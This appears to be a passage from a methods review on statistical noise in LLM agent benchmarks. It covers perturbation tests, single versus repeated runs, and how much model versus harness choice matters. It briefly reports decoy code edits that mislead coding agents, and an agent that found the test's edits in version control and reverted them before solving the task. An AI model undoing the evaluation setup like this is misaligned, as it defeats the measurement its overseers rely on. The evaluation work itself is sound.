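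Even this may be too low. The websites kept changes from earlier runs, which could push some of the differences between runs consistently in one direction. The coin-toss calculation doesn't account for that. When the researchers replayed 133 individual steps with two locally hosted models, the models made the same choices every time. Their complete runs still varied because the sites and the timing changed.

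The unstable tasks were mostly ones the agent was able to solve. About half of the tasks it had solved with more than one way of showing the page changed outcome on a rerun, compared with 2.9% of the others. The noise floor will therefore differ between models and websites. Wei and colleagues measured theirs for two of their eight combinations of model and task set, using only ten tasks for one of the two, and applied it to the other six.

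Researchers can test for an average effect without borrowing a noise floor, because their own clean and perturbed runs supply the discordant pairs that McNemar's test needs. But they need reruns of the same condition to find out how many of those pairs would have differed without the perturbation.

### When the results are not independent

These calculations assume that random variation in one task's result is independent of random variation in another's. Benchmarks often violate this assumption because several tasks share the same files or setting.

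In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) studied whether an agent's record of one task helps it with a related task. They ran each of 100 tasks from APEX-Agents once per condition. With only a summary of the earlier work, the agent passed 40 tasks. With the summary and the detailed record of its actions, it passed 52, gaining 14 tasks and losing 2 (McNemar's test, P = 0.004).

But the 100 tasks came from just 16 shared settings. When Zhang and Lin treated each setting as a unit, the P-value rose to 0.047. They had also made 24 main comparisons, and correcting the original test for all of them raised its P-value to 0.075. Researchers who test twelve perturbation families face the same problem, because one of the twelve may well look harmful by chance.

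A single chance event can also affect a whole set of runs. Jarmak describes a 2018 study by Reimers and Gurevych that compared single scores from identical machine-learning systems and found apparently significant differences in up to 26% of comparisons, rather than the expected 5%. For a trained system, one lucky training run can improve many answers at once. Similarly, if the company hosting an agent's model updates it between the clean and perturbed runs, the update could change many of the perturbed results at once. Alternating clean and perturbed runs would prevent such an update from looking like an effect of the perturbation.

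### Two explanations for the same table

Now suppose that the agent's results split evenly:

| | Passes with the draft | Fails with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without the draft | 25 | 25 |
| Fails without the draft | 25 | 25 |

The estimated average loss is zero, with a 95% interval from about −14 to 14 points. But at least two very different explanations fit the table.

The agent might have a success probability of 0.5 on every folder, with or without the draft. The draft would then have no effect, and each of the four combinations would have a probability of 0.25 and an expected count of 25.

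Alternatively, the agent might be perfectly consistent. It always passes 25 folders and always fails another 25, with or without the draft. It passes another 25 only without the draft, and the remaining 25 only with it. The draft then determines the result on half of the folders, and the average loss is zero only because the harm and the help cancel out.

One run per condition can't distinguish between these explanations. No table of single-trial results can rule out a perfectly consistent agent, because such an agent could have produced any of them.

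The ambiguity remains when there is a net loss. In the original table, with 40, 25, 15 and 20 tasks, if the agent is consistent, the draft breaks 25 folders and repairs 15. But if the draft instead lowers the success probability from 0.85 to 0.75 on half of the folders and from 0.45 to 0.35 on the other half, the expected counts are 39.75, 25.25, 15.25 and 19.75, which is almost the same table. In that case, the draft does the same modest harm to every folder, and no folder goes from certain success to certain failure.

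Under this second explanation, if the clean run were simply repeated, the agent would on average pass about 19 folders the first time and fail them the second, compared with 25 when the second run includes the draft. A developer who examined those 25 failures for the draft's effects would be looking mostly at failures due to chance. So even if the average loss is real, a pass that becomes a failure doesn't prove that the perturbation caused that failure.

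Zhang and Lin report a real example of this ambiguity. In one comparison, they gave the agent the full history of an earlier task, from either before or after it had repaired its mistakes. The agent passed 45 of the 100 new tasks in both conditions, but the outcome changed on 20 tasks, with ten gains and ten losses. They describe the gains on some tasks as offset by losses on others, though they also note that one run per condition can't separate an effect on a particular task from random variation between runs.

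Noise alone could explain all 20 changes. If p(1 − p) averages 0.10, two identical runs differ on 20% of tasks. For the coding agent DeepSWE-preview, the average is 0.075 to 0.100, so two identical runs would differ on 15% to 20% of tasks. In each of Zhang and Lin's eight main comparisons in this setting, between 16 and 27 tasks changed, whatever information the agent had received. A large and constant amount of run noise would produce such similar numbers, although each kind of information might also have had its own effect.

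### Why the number of changed results is a poor measure of harm

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why this problem is not solved well by comparing the number of results that change under perturbation with the number that change when the clean runs are repeated. They study bias tests for medical agents, which change only the description of a patient's background and count how often the agent's decision changes. Perturbation tests have the same design.

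For a task with success probabilities p and q, the two runs differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the average of the rates at which two clean runs and two perturbed runs would disagree with each other. The perturbation adds only the square of the change it causes in the success probability. If it lowers that probability from 0.6 to 0.5, a clean run and a perturbed run disagree 50% of the time, compared with 49% from noise alone. Detecting that difference would take a very large number of runs.

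The direction of the changes is much more informative. In the same example, the agent passes only the clean version 30% of the time and only the perturbed version 20% of the time. McNemar's test uses this imbalance, but it misses effects that cancel because they go in opposite directions on different tasks.

Comparing how many results change under a perturbation with how many change when only the clean condition is rerun can even be misleading. Suppose a perturbation lowers the success probability from 0.4 to 0.1. The clean and perturbed runs differ 42% of the time, but two clean runs differ 48% of the time. Fewer results change under the perturbation, despite the serious harm it does, because the agent fails so regularly that its results are more predictable.

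The noise also varies between decisions and models. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran an agent ten times on each of 16 invented medical cases. Two runs on the same case led to different decisions 8.7% of the time overall. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no definite criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A noise rate taken from another study could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

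### Case studies chosen because the result changed

Xu and colleagues read 30 failures of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all from tasks where the clean run had passed. As with the edited spreadsheet questions, this selection produces failures even when a perturbation has no effect. An agent that passes every task with probability 0.8, perturbed or not, would pass the clean run and fail the perturbed one in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the 300 pairs, or about 48. Every failed run contains a mistake, and a reader who knows where the edit is may be inclined to link the mistake to it. Mixing in failures from repeated clean runs, without telling the reader which are which, would help.

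The agent's behavior can still be good evidence of the edit's effect. In the acquisition task, the edit removed one number from the agent's notes, and the agent's wrong answer was exactly the product of the remaining two. Run noise is unlikely to explain this match, although only repeated runs could show how often the edit leads to this mistake.

Another of their cases is less clear. The agent had to decide whether a company's published profit forecast required an additional filing with the US securities regulator. The edit directed it to an internal policy note instead of earlier filings. With this edit, the agent read a draft legal memo, never opened the relevant precedent and gave the wrong answer. It answered correctly in its clean run, but one success doesn't show how often it would overlook the precedent without the edit.

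Thirteen of the failures began with a corrupted value, which suggests that the edit caused them. The other 17 began with mistakes such as faulty code, a forgotten requirement or an invented detail. Agents make these mistakes on clean tasks too, so it is harder to tell whether the edit contributed to those failures.

The scores give some further evidence that the perturbations harmed this model. It passed 7 of the 25 clean tasks on Toolathlon. Those 7 tasks have 7 × 12 = 84 perturbed versions, of which it failed 20 and passed 64. Its overall perturbed score of 21.4% also corresponds to about 64 passes, so it must have failed nearly every perturbed version of the 18 tasks it had failed when clean. If the perturbations had no effect, we would expect roughly as many changes from failure to pass as from pass to failure.

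Still, 20 losses and almost no gains are weaker evidence than McNemar's test would indicate. The test treats each loss as an independent coin toss, but all 20 depend on just seven successful clean runs. If the agent passes a task only 20% of the time but happened to pass it in the clean run, that task alone would contribute nearly ten losses.

### A consistency score that one run always maximizes

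Rabanser and colleagues estimate their consistency measure by replacing each task's unknown pass probability p with p̂, the share of passes in K runs, and averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. With only one run per task, p̂ is either 0 or 1, so the score is always a perfect 1.

To see why, note that p̂ has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/K. So 2p̂ − 1 has an average of 2p − 1 and a variance of 4p(1 − p)/K. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

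average of (2p̂ − 1)² = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

When K = 1, the right-hand side is 4p² − 4p + 1 + 4p − 4p² = 1, whatever the value of p. This is because p̂ is either 0 or 1 after one run, and the score is 1 in both cases, so even an agent that succeeds on each task with probability 0.5 would appear perfectly consistent.

With five runs, as in their tests, some of this upward bias remains. An agent with p = 0.5 on every task has a true consistency of 0 but scores 0.2 on average. Researchers can remove the bias with the formula

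corrected score = (K × score − 1)/(K − 1).

With five runs, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.625. With one run, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is correct because a single run contains no information about consistency. The bias doesn't change the expected ranking of agents that each have five runs per task, but it would make an agent with three runs look more consistent than an equally consistent agent with ten.

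An earlier preprint by Rabanser and colleagues gave a different formula, and their current version thanks four readers for spotting the mistake. The old formula was essentially

1 − (sample variance of the results)/(p̂(1 − p̂)).

For pass-or-fail results, the sample variance equals p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). With five runs, every task with mixed results would score 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, whether the agent passed it four times or three. The corrected definition gives 0.36 for four passes and 0.04 for three, so it measures how mixed the results are.

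### One clean run behind twelve comparisons

Xu and colleagues compare all twelve perturbation families with the same clean run of each task. We can use the Toolathlon scores to check whether each model had only one clean run per task. Each Toolathlon run either passes or fails, so one run on each of 25 tasks can only give a multiple of 4%. Nine of the ten clean scores are multiples of 4%. GPT-5.6-Sol's score is 34.0%, which would fit 17 passes in 50 runs, so this model may have had two clean runs per task. We can't check the APEX-Agents scores this way because that benchmark gives partial credit.

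The 4-point steps change relative loss a lot when the clean score is low. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.2 both scored 7.1% on the perturbed Toolathlon tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max passed three clean tasks and GLM-5.2 passed four. Relative loss is therefore 40.8% for Qwen3.8-Max and 55.6% for GLM-5.2, the highest of all the models. Xu and colleagues call GLM-5.2 the least robust model on this benchmark, but the whole difference in relative loss between these two models comes from one clean run of one task.

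An unusually good clean run makes all twelve perturbation families look harmful, and averaging over the families doesn't remove the error. Let σ be the standard deviation, due to run noise, of a score from 25 runs. If the clean and perturbed runs are equally noisy, then

variance of the average loss = σ² + σ²/12.

The first term, the error in the clean score, stays the same however many families the researchers add. If the tasks were as unstable as those in the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, σ would be about 6.7 points and the average loss would have a standard deviation of 7.0 points. With a separate clean run for each family, that standard deviation would be 2.7 points.

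The Toolathlon tasks seem to have been much more stable than that. The ten models' losses range from 3.7 to 9.0 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If each loss included an independent error of around 7 points, the losses would almost certainly be more spread out. Perhaps most of the tasks were either too hard for a given model or well within its ability. On APEX-Agents, the losses range from 1.0 to 41.0 points, so their spread doesn't show that those tasks were similarly stable.

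The average over all ten models is more reliable, because each model has its own clean runs. Even with an error of 7.0 points per model, the average would have a standard deviation of about 7.0/√10 = 2.2 points, far less than the average loss of 15.3 points on APEX-Agents. The baseline error also cancels when two families are compared for the same model. If corrupted procedures and corrupted tool descriptions share a clean score, the difference between their losses is the difference between their perturbed scores.

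The shared clean runs also make it harder to tell whether different perturbations harm the same tasks. Xu and colleagues took correlations between perturbation families as a sign of shared sensitivity. They adjusted for each task's clean result, but one result is a poor guide to how reliable the agent is on that task. Suppose the agent passes the clean runs of two tasks, one with a success probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.5. Even if no perturbation has any effect, the agent will fail about half of the perturbed versions of the second task in every family. The families' losses will then be correlated because the agent is less reliable on some tasks, even though the perturbations expose no common weakness.

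## Can one run per model and harness show which matters more?

One run per model and harness can reveal a pairing that works very badly, but it usually can't show whether the model or the harness matters more. Published estimates disagree widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found 7.8 times as much variance between harnesses as between models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) attributes 2.7% of the variance in its results to the model and 0.3% to the harness. Most of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses the researchers chose, and the rest comes from how they treated differences between tasks and from random variation between runs.

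### Four parts of a cell's score

We can write the average score of one model in one harness as

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run noise.

Suppose two models each run once in two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Average | 65 | 61 | 63 |

Model A and Harness 1 are each 2 points above the overall mean of 63. If the two effects simply added up, model A would score 63 + 2 + 2 = 67 in Harness 1. It scored 70, which leaves 3 points unexplained. Model A may suit Harness 1 especially well (an interaction), or it may have had a lucky run (noise). With one run per cell, the table shows only the sum of the interaction and the noise, and no calculation on it can separate them. A second run of every cell would help, because two runs of the same cell share the interaction but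 not the noise.

Noise also makes harnesses look more different than they are. Take one model in several harnesses, and let σ² be the variance that run noise gives to a cell's score in a single run. Each observed score is the true score plus an independent error, so the variances add. With r runs per cell,

expected variance across harnesses = true variance across harnesses + σ²/r.

After one run each, the scores of seven equally good harnesses would have a variance of about σ², the variance between repeated runs. Noise adds the same amount to the variance between models, but this matters less if the models truly differ a lot. If the true variances are 1 for harnesses and 16 for models, and noise adds 3 to both, the ratio of harness variance to model variance more than triples, from 1/16 to 4/19.

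Results on individual tasks can give an upper bound on σ because, as with clean and perturbed runs, the spread of the paired differences across tasks includes the run noise. But this method misses events that affect a whole cell, such as a model update, which only a repeat on another day would reveal.

### Harness-Bench and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

Yao and colleagues built Harness-Bench to compare harnesses on realistic office and engineering work. Each task has three to seven separately graded parts, and a run earns full credit only if it passes all of them and breaks no safety rule. They ran the 274 general tasks with all ten models and all seven harnesses. They ran each of the 20,454 combinations only once, at temperature 1, and say in their limitations statement that repeated runs "would quantify execution variability".

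For nine of the ten models, the average score on general tasks differs by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness. The best harness also changes from model to model. But there would be some gap between the highest and lowest of seven scores even if all the harnesses were equally good.

GPT-5.6 Sol's full-credit rate ranged from 22.99% in Claude Code to 32.12% in Hermes, a span of 9.1 points, or 25 tasks. Its average over the seven harnesses was 27.4%. If the model had a 27.4% chance of full credit on every task in every harness, the standard deviation of one cell's rate would be

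√(0.274 × 0.726 / 274) = 0.027, or 2.7 points.

The gap between the largest and smallest of seven independent, normally distributed values averages about 2.70 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 2.7 points, run noise alone would produce an average gap of 2.70 × 2.7 = 7.3 points, not far below the observed 9.1.

This is an upper bound because the calculation treats the whole variance p̄(1 − p̄) as run noise, although part of it comes from differences in difficulty between tasks.

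The paired results give a tighter estimate of the noise. Yao and colleagues report that Sol's full-credit rate was 6.2 points lower in Nanobot than in OpenClaw, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 11.0. That interval implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for the difference, and so a standard deviation of at most about 2.5/√2 = 1.8 points for a single cell. If the other harnesses are similarly noisy, the expected span from noise alone falls to 4.8 points, and a span of 9.1 would occur less than 1% of the time. The harness therefore probably affects how often Sol earns full credit. For four of the other nine models, the span was between 4.0 and 6.2 points, about what noise would produce.

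The variance formula gives a similar correction for Sol's average score, which includes partial credit. The sample variance of that score across the seven harnesses is 4.3, and the paired interval for the same two harnesses suggests that run noise contributes up to 1.7 of this. The true standard deviation across harnesses may then be about 1.6 points, rather than the observed 2.1.

Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. If the 274 tasks are independent and each is scored between 0 and 100, run noise in an average has a standard deviation of at most 50/√274 = 3.0 points, or 4.3 for the difference between two cells. The gap is nine times that, so a single run is enough to show it.

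There are two possible reasons in the logs for Qwen's failures in Goose. First, Qwen repeatedly called a tool named "read" or "read_file", which Goose doesn't have. In 261 inspected runs, it made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't offer, and none in OpenCode. Those calls occurred on only 33 tasks, so they can explain at most about a third of the gap. Second, Qwen tended to stop early in Goose, with a median of 5 model requests per task compared with 15 in OpenCode. In a task about recovering certificates, it eventually found the information it needed but never wrote a plan and left six required files missing. Other models used Goose's command line to read files, and for two of them Goose was the best of the seven harnesses.

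### The estimates side by side

Several other studies combine models and harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three purpose-built harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Dan and colleagues tested three models in three existing harnesses on 642 coding tasks. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) used five models and five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, from clinical calculations to hospital paperwork.

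*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested all but one pairing of 12 models and five harnesses, with 53,100 runs on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three harnesses on coding tasks and reran most pairings unchanged. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) compared four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 26.7 points.

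To compare the studies, we can divide the variation in cell scores into shares for the model, the harness and the remainder. Each share is the sum of the squared model, harness or remainder effects over all the cells, divided by the total sum of squares. Wang, Zhao and Ding report these shares, as do Koc and colleagues, and we can calculate the other studies' shares from their published scores. We leave the small comparison by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues for the discussion of noise.

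| Study | Models × harnesses | Tasks | Runs per task and cell | Range of model averages | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 | 2 | 57–59 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Yao and colleagues, without Qwen and Gemma | 8 × 7 | 274 | 1 | 66–71 | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Yao and colleagues, all models | 10 × 7 | 274 | 1 | 53–71 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
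| Wang, Zhao and Ding | 5 × 5 | 107 | 3 | Varies by type of task | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Koc and colleagues, five best models | 5 × 5 | 100 | 9 | 47–63 | 66% | 17% | 18% |
| Yao and colleagues, without Qwen | 9 × 7 | 274 | 1 | 57–71 | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 | 1 | 89–97 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Koc and colleagues, 11 models | 11 × 5 | 100 | 9 | 19–63 | 96% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Liu and Han, hard tasks | 7 × 3 | 45 | 1 to 3 | 26–82 | 96% | 0.2% | 4% |

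Percentages are rounded. The nine runs in *ShellBench* are three at each of three levels of reasoning effort.

### How the choice of systems decides the answer

The model accounts for the smallest share of the differences in scores when the models are most alike. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately chose three models whose scores on a public coding leaderboard were within 0.8 points of each other, but used harnesses designed to differ. The simplest harness never retries a failed tool call and never shortens the accumulated text. The most elaborate retries failed calls, summarizes old steps, checks its own work and can return to an earlier state. Switching from the simplest to the most elaborate raised the three models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points.

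The paper limits its claim to long tasks and comparable leading models, and says the ratio of 7.8 isn't universal. Within those limits, the result is useful to someone choosing between similar models who might otherwise use a very basic harness. It doesn't show how much the choice between two well-developed harnesses matters.

The shares in Harness-Bench depend heavily on which models are included. With all ten models, the model's share is 51%, and Qwen's failures in two harnesses account for much of the rest, so removing Qwen raises the model's share to 71%. Also removing Gemma-4-31B, which averaged more than 8 points below every other remaining model across the seven harnesses, lowers it to 31%. Among the eight models left, the model and the harness appear about equally important, and about three quarters of the harness's share comes from Nanobot, which scored about 3 points below the average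 harness.

The same thing happened when Koc and colleagues narrowed their comparison. The harness share was 0.4% across all 11 models, which included both leading systems and small ones, and 16.5% among the five best. The share rose because the five best models differed less from one another, not because the harnesses had a larger effect.

Large gaps on public leaderboards also depend on which harnesses researchers compare. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe HAL, a shared system for testing agents, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. For most benchmarks they used a harness specialized for that kind of task, and for three they also used a general-purpose one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues quote HAL results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialized harness and 34% in the general one, and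 GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. For o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points.

With 50 tasks, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of at most 10 points, so noise is unlikely to explain gaps of 34 points or more. But these gaps are between a harness built for repairing code and one that wasn't. They might also come partly from faulty connections between the harness and the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal benchmark adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

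Choosing similar models also makes changes in their ranking poor evidence of an interaction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the order of each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and found that it reversed in six of nine comparisons. Six is the maximum, because each of the three pairs of models produces either no reversals or two. If the models were equally good and chance decided their order in each harness, a pair would keep the same order in all three harnesses only a quarter of the time, so the expected number of reversals would be 3 × ¾ × 2 = 4.5. Some of the margins were tiny, such as Kimi K2.6's lead of half a point over GPT-5.4 in the middle harness.

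### What averaging over tasks removes

Dan and colleagues' figure of 0.3% and the 9% in the table describe the same results. The 0.3% comes from dividing up the variance in individual passes and failures. The task accounted for 31.7% of that variance, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% includes run noise and any effects that a model or harness has only on particular tasks. The researchers can't separate these because they counted only one attempt per task in each cell.

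Averaging each cell over 642 tasks removes the differences in difficulty between tasks and most of the noise. The model, harness and their interaction make up 3.3% of the original variance. Of that 3.3%, the model accounts for 80%, the harness for 9% and the interaction for 11%. A harness can therefore explain almost none of the variation in single results and still matter in comparisons of average scores.

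Dan and colleagues still disagree with Zhang, Xu and colleagues after the change of scale. Zhang, Xu and colleagues calculate the variance across harnesses for each model and average it over the models, then calculate the variance across models for each harness and average it over the harnesses. Dividing the first average by the second gives their 7.8. The same calculation on the cell scores from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives 0.22. The choice of systems can explain this difference. One model, Inkling, scored about 8 points below the other two, and those two solved at least 95% of tasks in every harness, so no harness could raise their scores much.

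Wang, Zhao and Ding prove that both averages in this ratio contain the whole interaction, so whether the ratio is above or below 1 depends only on the separate effects of model and harness. A large interaction moves the ratio closer to 1, but the interaction can be the most important part of the results for someone choosing a particular pairing.

Averaging can also hide a harness effect that occurs only on some kinds of task. In *MedicalHarness*, the harness accounted for 12% of the variance averaged over four kinds of task, but for 25% when agents had to find facts in a patient history too long to fit in the model's input. Liu and Han found that, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on 45 hard coding tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on 445 others.

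### How much of the remainder is noise

Repeated runs make it possible to estimate the noise and subtract it. Wang, Zhao and Ding attribute 12% of the variance to the interaction and 18% to differences between runs. But some noise remains in the interaction share, because each cell's average rests on only three runs. With five models and five harnesses, the interaction has 4 × 4 = 16 degrees of freedom, which is the number of residuals that can vary freely once the averages are fixed. The differences between runs have 25 × 2 = 50. Noise should therefore contribute about

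18% × 16/50 = 5.8%

to the interaction share, or roughly half of the reported 12%. It adds only about 1.4 percentage points to the harness share, which has four degrees of freedom.

In *ShellBench*, noise is a much smaller part of the remainder. Agents passed at least one of three attempts in 61.2% of cases and all three in 28.2%, so the three attempts disagreed in 33.0%. The chance of disagreement is 3p(1 − p), which makes the average of p(1 − p) equal to 0.11. A cell score based on 900 runs then has a standard deviation of

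√(0.11/900) = 0.011, or 1.1 points.

The interaction and noise together have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Noise accounts for only about a tenth of that variance, so most of it is real interaction between model and harness. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code and between 62.6% and 64.7% in the other four harnesses, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best in Claude Code. The harness averages differ by only 2.4 points because such gains and losses partly cancel.

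Harness-Bench has no repeated runs, but its paired intervals allow a rough comparison with noise. If the other cells are as noisy as Sol's, noise could account for up to about half of the 41% remainder among the eight similar models. Noise is unlikely to explain the largest residuals, though. Kimi-K3 scored 7 points lower in Claude Code than its average and the harness's average would predict, while noise should give residuals a standard deviation of little more than 1 point.

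Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran each cell twice, and in all nine cells the two scores differ by no more than 1 point out of 100. When Liu and Han reran one model on the easier tasks of the same benchmark, 6% to 8% of tasks changed outcome. If 7% changed, two scores on 100 tasks would be within 1 point of each other about 44% of the time, and all nine pairs would be that close less than once in a thousand attempts. Either the agents in the nine cells were unusually repeatable, or something made the two runs less independent than intended. Ordinary run noise still wouldn't explain the harness effect, since all three models improved at both steps from the simplest harness to the most elaborate.

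The τ-bench result is much weaker. The maximum change of 26.7 points corresponds to four tasks out of 15. If each cell had one run and the model had a 50% chance on every task, the standard deviation of a cell score would be 12.9 points. The expected gap between the best and worst scores of four equally good harnesses would be 2.06 times that, or 26.6 points. Differences in task difficulty would lower this figure, but Zhang, Motaali and colleagues report the largest shift they observed, and choosing the largest favors lucky and unlucky runs.

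Liu and Han provide the most direct comparison between changing the harness and rerunning the agent unchanged. On the 45 hard tasks, the median share of tasks with a different outcome was 13% after a rerun, 13% after a change of harness and 26% after a change of model. The matching 13% figures are only weak evidence that the harness doesn't matter because, as with perturbations, a moderate drop in performance barely changes the share of tasks with a different outcome. A harness that lowered the agent's chance of success by 10 percentage points on every task might raise that share by only about one point.

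Their average scores are better evidence. On the larger set of 445 tasks, they compared three pairs of harnesses on each of four models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the 90% interval for the difference was within 5 points of zero. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over the four models, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

One of their reruns shows that, even on this many tasks, a single run can produce a significant difference between harnesses that is not significant over both runs. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, with a P-value of 0.024 after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs the gap was 1.8 points, and no difference remained significant after correction.

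Noise can also make harnesses seem good at different tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Yao and colleagues found 25 tasks on which only Codex earned full credit and 31 on which only OpenCode did. Choosing the better harness for each task in hindsight would have raised the full-credit rate by 9.1 points. They say these differences depend on the model, because only 21 of the 56 tasks had the same winner when they averaged the other nine models' results, but chance would also produce little agreement.

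Liu and Han repeated runs with the two Qwen models to test whether each harness has its own set of tasks that it reliably solves. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on the same task in both runs, and the same harness succeeded both times in only five of them. When they compared models, the same model succeeded both times on 10 of 15 tasks. The samples are small, but they give no sign that harnesses have such sets.

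### When the pairing matters

Single runs can provide evidence of an interaction between model and harness if researchers check it on tasks they didn't use to find it. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on one part of their task set and tested the choice on the rest. This raised the full-credit rate by 2.5 to 2.7 points compared with using one harness for all models. A harness chosen because of lucky runs on the first tasks would have had no advantage on the others, unless something had affected every run of that model with that harness. Matching harnesses to models thus helped agents complete more tasks fully, but the gain in their average score was essentially zero.

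Some pairings of model and harness score badly because the agent doesn't return an answer. On the clinical calculations and patient-history questions, Wang, Zhao and Ding compared how often each model gave an answer with how well it did on the questions it answered in every harness. For a given model and type of task, the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. In eight of ten cases, scores on the shared questions differed by only 2 to 6 points. A capable model can therefore score badly because the harness stops too early or lets the agent run out of time.

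Liu and Han traced another failure to a limit on the length of a single response. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended at the limit, and all but one failed. They then raised the limit and reran the affected tasks. OpenCode passed 99 of 146 runs, compared with 86 under the old limit. The difference has a P-value of 0.076, which is only moderate evidence that the limit was responsible, even though they had repeated runs and a specific cause to test.

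## What does repetition reveal about robustness across models and harnesses?

Repeated runs show that harmless changes to a project's code make coding agents fail slightly more often on average. Some pairings of model and harness are probably affected more than others, but the runs don't reliably rank models by robustness. The most detailed evidence comes from *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which ran each agent 20 times on every clean task and 20 times on altered copies.

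Their paper first appeared in August 2026 as *A Jagged Frontier*. The later version has a new title and describes the generator of altered copies as a program in a purpose-built language. The main figures in its abstract are unchanged, with a largest loss of 6.7 percentage points and a significant loss in 6 of 16 configurations.

### Changing code without changing what it does

In each task, an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. The perturbation rewrites code elsewhere in the project so that it looks different but does the same thing. Mahmud and colleagues use 14 kinds of change:

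| Part of the code | Changes |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Swap the two branches and negate the test; split "A and B" into two nested tests; turn "a > b" into "b < a"; add a double negation |
| Loops | Write out one pass of a loop separately; replace a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop |
| Names and expressions | Turn "a + b" into "b + a"; rename local variables; split a piece of text into two joined pieces |
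| Code with no effect | Wrap lines in a test that is always true; catch errors and immediately pass them on; insert lines that never run |
| Decoys | Store a likely search term in a variable that nothing reads; add a method with a plausible name that does nothing |

Agents often navigate a large project by searching its files for words from the problem report. The decoys exploit this by placing such words in unused, irrelevant text. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a keyword from the report and was misled by several decoys.

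A change that is harmless in a short program can break a large one. For example, "a + b" equals "b + a" for numbers, but joining two pieces of text in the opposite order gives a different result. The researchers therefore swap the two sides only where a code-analysis tool can confirm that both have a suitable type, and they skip any change they can't confirm is safe. They also validated the changes with the test suites of SymPy, sqlfluff and xarray. These tests would expose many mistakes, though passing them doesn't prove that two programs always behave identically.

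A random sampler builds each variant by drawing three of the 14 kinds of change, then choosing which files to edit and where, leaving some suitable places untouched. A single variant can contain thousands of edits. The sampler gets no feedback from the agent, so it doesn't search for especially harmful variants, whereas Wang, Chen and colleagues used their noise generator to do so.

This many edits are easy to notice, and with early settings agents often used version control to undo them all. The researchers then limited the number of decoy keywords, among other things, but some agents still noticed the changes. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 found the edits in the project's latest commit and reverted them before writing its fix. It then worked on the clean task, so runs like this make the measured loss smaller than it would be if the agent had to work with the altered code.

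### Twenty runs in each condition

The study paired two harnesses with four models: Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and keeps one continuous history. OpenCode offers more than a dozen tools and can pass work to subagents with their own histories. Each pairing attempted 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. With 20 clean runs and 20 perturbed runs per task, the total was

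4 × 2 × 54 × 40 = 17,280 runs.

The researchers chose tasks that Opus 4.5 had already solved once. That first success could have been lucky, so comparing against the 20 new clean runs avoids overstating the loss.

Each of the 20 perturbed runs used a different variant. This design estimates the average effect more efficiently than running fewer variants several times each, but it can't show which variants are hard.

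The table averages the results over the four models.

| Benchmark and harness | Clean success | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, mini-SWE-agent | 89.1% | 1.3 points | 2.7 (MiniMax) |
| Verified, OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 points | 5.5 (Qwen) |
| Pro, mini-SWE-agent | 76.4% | 1.9 points | 6.7 (Opus) |
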